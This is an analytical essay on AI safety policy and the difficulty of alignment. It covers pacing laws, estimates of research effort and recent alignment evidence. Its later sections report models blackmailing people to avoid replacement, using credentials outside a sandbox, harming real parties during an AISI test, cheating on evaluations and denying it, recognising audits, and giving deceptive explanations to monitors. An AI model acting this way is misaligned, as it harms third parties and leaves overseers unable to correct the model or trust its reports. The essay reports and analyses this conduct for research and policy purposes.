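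In the fast case, shortening adoption from five years to one helps more than doubling the speed of research. Even an instant discovery would raise the chance to only 35%, because the five-year wait would remain. Writing standards, training inspectors and building factories in advance can therefore have a large effect. Governments did some of this in 2020 when they ordered COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished.

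The model suits one-try problems best, because it treats the first harm as the end of the race. With asbestos and CFCs, people could still prevent most of the later harm, and visible damage can shorten the lag by persuading people to act. The rates are also unlikely to stay constant. A technology may be too weak to cause the harm for some years, which helps in the same way as a delay. If its capabilities then grow quickly, the yearly risk may rise well above *b*.

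The formula also assumes that the discovery and the harm are independent, which may not be true of AI, since the same models can speed up research on safeguards and bring the danger closer. Like Cotton-Barratt's model, it assumes that a solution exists, and a 20% chance that none does would lower every result in the table by a fifth. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing ways of improving the odds, but not as forecasts for any real technology.

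### What a delay has to achieve

Delaying the harm by five years exactly cancels a five-year lag in both the slow and the fast case, but only if research continues at full speed. In the slow case, the chance then rises from 24% back to 33%. If researchers worked at half speed during those five years, it would reach about 29%, and if they stopped completely, it would stay at 24%. A pause that stops the safety work along with the dangerous work delays the solution as much as the harm. Raising the chance to 50% in the slow case would require delaying the harm by about 13 years while research continues.

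Developers can gain time by releasing a technology in stages. OpenAI, fearing misuse, published a small version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model only in November. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay probably lost the company a significant part of its lead, but reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, in April. A staged release protects against harm by users if the model stays secure, but does little about harm the model could cause inside the company.

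Partial safeguards lower the rate of harm while people look for something better. The American aerosol ban of 1978, for example, reduced CFC emissions before new refrigerants were available. But a partial safeguard can also lengthen the adoption lag. After Britain introduced asbestos rules in 1931, companies cited the cleaner factories as evidence that the problem was over.

A pause gains the most time per decision but requires the most sacrifice from competitors. The biologists who put off their DNA experiments in 1974 were few and had little money at stake, so pausing was easier for them than it is for AI companies. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more tests. It also points out that every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers,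 so a company may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop tools for slowing the whole field, so that society would have the "option to buy time". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the letter and stresses that it did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

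### Amodei's 60–90 day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law to slow the most advanced AI developers. He is most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a more capable successor. Under his plan, a developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. The government could also block training or release when a model passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not propose values for those thresholds.

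Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A single wait of 90 days would hardly matter in the model of the race. In the fast case, it would raise the chance of success from 11.8% to 12.4%. But the wait would apply to each much more capable model. If a new generation takes six months and each wait adds a full three, the rate of harm falls by a third, and the chance of success rises to about 21% if safety research keeps its pace. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers could keep building with their older models during the wait. If each wait added only one month, the chance would be about 15%.

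Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, considers the proposed waits too short. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under the plan. Members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the fast case, delaying the harm by that long raises the chance from 12% to only 15–18%. His hope therefore depends on safety research becoming much more productive now that there are capable models to study.

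Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Approving models one by one might then give companies official endorsement without changing what they do. This is a serious objection to the capability thresholds. It applies less to the fixed wait, because regulators need only judge whether a model is much more capable than the last. They would still need a better measure of danger to decide when to extend the wait.

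Enforcement is another weak point. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's 14-day wait, and that the company decides what counts as exempt safety work. Amodei's plan would place independent evaluators inside every leading company, with access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this but finds that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. He also doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them.

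The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but the rules would not work for the many small custom models. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at the frontier, which answers much of the complaint about small models. The exemption does not help a challenger about to reach the frontier with far less money than Anthropic.

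Sacks argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission, since they set the pace. His post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), adds that product liability already gives them a motive, because a damaging cyberattack could cost them enormous sums. Liability may well encourage care about harms that are quick and easy to trace. The asbestos companies show that it can be weak when the harm is slow, and it cannot compensate anyone after a disaster that nobody survives. Amodei wants new rules as well as existing liability.

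Some people who favour preparing for a slowdown are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first agreeing on thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. They also want to avoid rules that put the more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Amodei would combine his rules with limits on China's access to advanced chips, though these are meant to preserve a lead, not to bring China into an agreement.

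Any such law also takes time to adopt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company had supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. In the model's fast case, the harm has a 19% chance of arriving in any given year, including the years before a law passes.

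## AI alignment as a present case

Whether people can align AI in time depends partly on how much work remains, and informed people's estimates of that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, illustrated the disagreement with a line of increasing difficulty that has five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the American Moon landing programme), P versus NP, and impossible. Curves over the line show how likely different groups think each level of difficulty is, an idea Olah took from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic's curve is highest between steam engine and Apollo and has a second peak near impossible.

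If alignment is about as hard as the Apollo program, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, governments or companies could pay for a solution. If it is more like the P versus NP problem, extra money may achieve little for decades, and the case for halting AI development becomes much stronger.

The labels are ambiguous, however. "As hard as the steam engine" can mean that alignment needs about as much effort as the steam engine did, or that people can solve it the way they solved boiler explosions, by studying boilers that had burst. Someone who means only the first can still think that people will get just one try at alignment, and even a modest job is hard to get right without practice.

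### Putting person-years to the scale

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the work behind each mark.

| Problem | What the estimate counts | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | Safety work only, including boiler inspectors | 15,000–30,000 | 200 years |
| Apollo | All the rocketry that led to it | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
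| P versus NP | Work so far, with no solution yet | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment | Work so far, with no solution yet | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

Language models supplied most of these figures. For alignment, they started from a published count of full-time safety researchers and adjusted it for people the count had missed. Claude's estimates were at most 12,600 person-years, while ChatGPT's went up to 26,000. The essay could not explain the difference, so it combined the lowest and highest figures, added some related theory, and used about 10,000 as a middle value.

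The lower total for steam is too high, because the separate items add up to 12,600–29,500 person-years. The estimate of 10,000–20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors also doesn't match its description of 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, which would be 22,500–67,500. Even if their number rose steadily from zero, the result would be about 11,000–34,000.

Inspections, which mostly applied known rules, make up more than two thirds of the steam total. Excluding them, steam safety took 2,600–9,500 person-years, with a middle value of about 5,000. Alignment has probably had twice as much research already and is still unfinished. This supports the essay's view that alignment is harder than steam engine safety, unless today's researchers achieve less per year.

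The Apollo figure has the opposite problem, because it includes everyone who built the rockets. Scientific work made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. If the same share applied to Apollo, its research would have taken about 280,000 person-years, which is 28 times what alignment has had so far, rather than the 350 times implied by the full figure.

P versus NP is near the end of Olah's line because people believe that solving it needs an idea nobody has had, which extra workers might not find. Mathematicians have spent less time on it than inspectors spent on boilers, so the marks on the line don't simply measure effort. AI systems' proofs of other famous conjectures in 2026 make even P versus NP look less forbidding than it did when Olah drew the line.

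### How much of the work is done

The essay compares how far alignment, steam engine safety and the rocketry behind Apollo had come after similar amounts of work, and suggests that alignment looks less advanced than steam safety was at that stage but more advanced than rocketry. By about 1870, after some 3,600 person-years of work, steam engineers had good safety valves, regular inspections and most of thermodynamics. Rocketry reached that total in 1945, with the German V-2 missile, and 27,000 person-years in 1954, when most informed people still thought a Moon landing was decades away.

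He estimates that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work, and calls this a gut feeling. A better estimate is hard to make because nobody can measure how much of a job is done without knowing what the whole job involves. An engineer in 1954 could have made such an estimate for Apollo if they had known it was fifteen years away. If alignment is 10% done, it would take 36,000 to 270,000 person-years in total.

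The field has been growing by roughly 20% a year. At that rate, the total effort will be two and a half times as large in five years, bringing the work from 10% to 25% done. With growth of 50% a year, the total would quadruple, bringing the work to 40% done, but neither rate is enough if superintelligence arrives by then.

This calculation assumes that every person-year completes the same share of the job. Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model instead estimates the chance of finishing. If a solution takes somewhere between the 10,000 person-years already spent and Apollo's 3.5 million, the chance of reaching it within five years is 16% with 20% growth and 24% with 50% growth. The chance would be 39% if AI did enough useful research to bring the total to 100,000 person-years. The forecast therefore depends more on how much AI can contribute than on which of the two growth rates is right.

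### What alignment researchers expect

Yudkowsky thinks that a simple solution may exist but that people will find it decades too late, as they did with better activation functions for neural networks. One reply is that such ideas come largely by luck, so one could come early. Suppose the median wait for an idea is 20 years. The chance of finding it within five years is then 16%. But if alignment needs three such ideas, and each is found independently, the chance of finding all three within five years is only 0.4%. If research went three times as fast, the chances would be 41% for one idea and 7% for all three. The case for his pessimism is much stronger if several ideas are missing than if only one is.

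Other researchers are encouraged by the way developers now build AI. In 2019 experts were still debating whether an AI system could learn human values. Language models now learn a great deal about what people want when they are first trained to predict huge amounts of human writing. This removes one obstacle that had looked serious, although understanding people's values does not make a model care about them.

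Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, considers current models fairly well aligned, but he still sees a substantial chance that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) argues that researchers have mostly faced the easy versions of the problem, in which people can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. People will lose this ability when models do things too complex for anyone to follow.

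In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which training might produce a dangerously misaligned model:

- Learning to predict text might do it alone. He gave this a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
- Rewarding a model for completing tasks might bring out a harmful character that it had learned from its reading. He gave this 10–15%.
- Training a model to pursue results over long periods might give it lasting goals of its own. He gave this 20–25%.

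If the three risks were independent, they implied a 32–43% chance of at least one catastrophe. Hubinger still worries most about models developing long-term goals, and thinks researchers have hardly encountered that danger yet. If a company trains a model to run a business profitably for years, the training rewards gaining money and influence and avoiding shutdown, because all of these help the model succeed. A model that came to want them for their own sake would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed it, and training would then have no bad behavior to correct.

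Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he wrote in January that the problem increasingly looks solvable because simple changes to training had worked so well. But he describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", since people still understand what the models produce. He and Hubinger largely agree about the evidence but differ in how far they expect progress on today's models to carry over to superhuman ones.

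Opinions vary much more widely outside Anthropic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and developers could keep learning from failures. David Dalrymple, who directs a British government research programme, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks international coordination and heavy investment could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes safe AI is possible, but says companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

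These experts are forecasting different things. Greenblatt's 7% assumes that governments make a great effort, and Dalrymple's estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. Russell, like Bohr in 1939, is judging both how hard the problem is and how hard people will try.

### OpenAI's four-year target

In 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team working on it. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, according to Filan's 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Both leaders left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike moved to Anthropic.

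With about seven months left, nobody has reached the goal. The team worked for less than a quarter of the planned time, so its fate is weak evidence about how difficult alignment is and better evidence about whether promises of future effort are kept. Forecasts based on a field growing by 20% or 50% a year should allow for companies changing their priorities.

### What the tests measured

Leike's optimism rests mainly on automated audits. One AI system puts the model under test in a tempting situation, such as a shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and another reads the record and scores the model's behaviour. Models from early 2025 had high rates of deception and cheating on several kinds of test, and most would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5, released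 in November, was better still. Adding some training examples and changing the rewards reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost zero. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

Anthropic reported another large improvement in November 2026. It tested whether models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) would use passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%, so the Mythos 5.2 result was probably not a fluke.

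A real incident had shown why this behaviour matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had given the model internet access, as was their standard practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

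Test results and incidents have sometimes led to different conclusions. In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", because of what such incidents had revealed. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

A better-behaved model can be more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic described an earlier version of Mythos as both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest in this respect. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients face more danger because the guide can take them to harder places. The fall from 39% to 3.1% cuts the rate of violations nearly 13-fold. If companies gave the new model 13 times as many tasks with the same temptation,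 there would be about as many violations as before, and each one could do more damage.

AI models also still cheat on tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated at times. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training matters more than ability. When testers asked the models what they had done, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated.

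### When a model suspects a test

These measurements are useful only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them, which has become harder to establish. In tests that AISI described in December 2026, an early version of Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving system are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

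Anthropic looked for the same suspicion of being tested in the model's internal activity during audits. An AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice, and found that it had in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company hardly estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

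Passing an audit is weaker evidence that a model is aligned when misaligned models recognise audits more often. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is secretly misaligned. An aligned model always passes an audit. A misaligned one passes whenever it recognises the audit, and otherwise fails 90% of the time. A pass lowers the forecaster's estimate to about 10% if a misaligned model would recognise 40% of audits, but only to about 19% if it would recognise 95%.

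More audits help if the model recognises each one independently of the others. A hundred such audits would have about a 99% chance of exposing the model that recognises 95% of them. But if all the audits share some feature that gives them away, the forecaster may learn little more from a hundred than from one. Redwood Research therefore proposes measuring how well models can detect and evade an audit before deciding how much to trust a good result.

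Leike has some evidence that this problem was small in 2025. His colleagues found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. The model became much less suspicious and also less misaligned. If it had only been pretending to be aligned, it should have looked more misaligned. His evidence does not cover the much more capable models of late 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as one of its limitations that awareness of tests might be more common than the company believed.

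Some people who work with the newest systems are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah, one concern is that models rewarded in training for passing tests learn to get the reward by bypassing restrictions. Another is that the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost.

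Anonymous accounts are hard to check, and worried employees are more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Still, these employees have seen systems that outside researchers have not, and many would probably earn more if the companies released those systems. Their doubts deserve more weight than a general suspicion of new technology. These doubts are about present methods and do not show that better ones are impossible.

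### Having AI do the research

The main plan for closing the gap is to have AI do most of the alignment research. Leike described it to Filan in 2023, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a model to do small research tasks, such as writing code, running an experiment or suggesting the next one.
2. They test whether it could deceive them or copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare these dangerous skills with its usefulness.
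3. People check its work while they can still understand it, and hand over more tasks as their trust grows.
4. Many copies of the model work out how to align a slightly better successor.
5. The successor does the same for the next model, until one is able to find methods for superintelligence that people could not have found themselves.

In this plan, people need to align only a model about as good at research as they are, whose work they can read, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Leike hoped that automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks would multiply research output by up to a thousand. But if checking the results took people even 5% of the time that the research used to take, the gain could not exceed twentyfold.

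Part of the plan is already in use. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all the research code for Leike's team and doing most of the reading of test records. But the benefit of AI tools was still modest in late 2025, when managers of alignment research said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep them. That implies the tools made staff about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. AI has sped up research considerably since then, although the gain is easiest to show on tasks with clear answers.

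Many important research decisions have no clear answers, such as which experiment is worth running or whether a surprising result means anything. Leike says that his team made little progress in 2025 on getting AI to make these decisions well, despite a good deal of work. He suggests compensating by having models try many ideas, select the most interesting findings and replicate them several times.

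A reader of his essay replied that this would not catch errors that the models share. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Suppose a flawed result has a 10% chance of getting past any one reviewer. Three independent reviewers would all miss it one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same model might have the same blind spot and all miss it one time in ten, in which case replicating the experiment with more copies would not help. The backup computer on Ariane 5 was identical to the primary and failed in the same way.

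The reader adds that judgement enters every part of the work, including how a model writes code and which results it plots, so people cannot check it all separately. As models surpass human ability, people also have fewer good examples to train them on. Using models from several companies would make the errors less similar, but probably not independent, because the companies train on much of the same text with similar methods. Independent human teams could repeat the most important results from scratch, though this would slow the work somewhat.

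Shared mistakes would be a problem even if every model were honest, but a misaligned model might also sabotage the research. Researchers have trained experimental models that do this, including one that habitually cheated on tests and sabotaged safety code that might have exposed it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary models behave this way by using four of them as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It also examined whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use, since their good behaviour would prove little if they could.

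Hubinger supports automating the research but thinks people must keep working on the hard parts themselves. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them, and people who have never worked on a problem cannot easily judge an AI system's solution to it. There may also be too little time to leave everything to the end. The LessWrong essay compares trusting imperfectly aligned AI with the whole job to asking what may be a fox to design the hen-house.

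### Which historical conditions hold

So far, AI developers have been able to learn from failures much as steamboat and aircraft builders did. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI stopped giving models internet access by default, and Anthropic examined all nine runs. One kind of failure fell 13-fold between two versions of a model, a far faster improvement than any in the history of boilers.

Alignment researchers are less certain to get accurate feedback. Work on adversarial examples went wrong for years because researchers tested defences badly, even though each test took only days. Alignment research has the same weakness, and training could also favour models whose faults don't show up in tests, much as a drug favours resistant viruses. Examining a model's internal activity may help, because a model that learns to behave well during a test may still have faults that are detectable there.

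Researchers also study the danger on a small scale by deliberately creating misaligned models too weak to do serious harm and testing which methods detect or correct them. This resembles Fermi's approach to the critical size of his reactor, but nobody has an equation that predicts how capable a model must be to resist correction successfully. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as another limitation of its risk assessment. If such a change occurs, tests on small models could mislead developers as the Mike explosion misled the planners of Castle Bravo.

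The most successful industries kept new designs close to old ones. AI development is favourable in this respect, since today's models are mostly larger and better-trained versions of earlier language models. But developers increasingly train them by rewarding results over long tasks, which is the kind of training Hubinger fears most.

Nature offers at best a partial example of success. The LessWrong essay argues that a simple mechanism can motivate even a mind that fully understands it. Its writer understands how hormones such as oxytocin make him care for his family, and he has no wish to escape their influence. His own case also supports the opposite conclusion, because evolution selected people for having descendants, yet he admits that he never got around to becoming a sperm donor. People kept the motives that evolution gave them, but those motives only loosely match what it selected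 for, and a similar mismatch in a superintelligence could be disastrous.

More funding could probably help alignment research. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, rose from 460 in summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later, and according to the essay, funding limits the field more than a lack of candidates does. It is less clear whether alignment is ready for a crash programme. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money after physicists had found a clear approach. Alignment researchers have a fairly clear approach to correcting faults they can see, but for overseeing superhuman systems they have several proposals and no agreement on which will work.

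Restraint is harder than it was for the biologists of 1974, but adoption could start quickly, because a company that found a solution could use it in its next model within months. Rivals might adopt it more slowly if it makes models less capable or more expensive, a drawback researchers call the alignment tax. Leike argued in 2023 that a high alignment tax would be acceptable for an automated researcher because it does not have to compete for customers, but the models that companies sell do.
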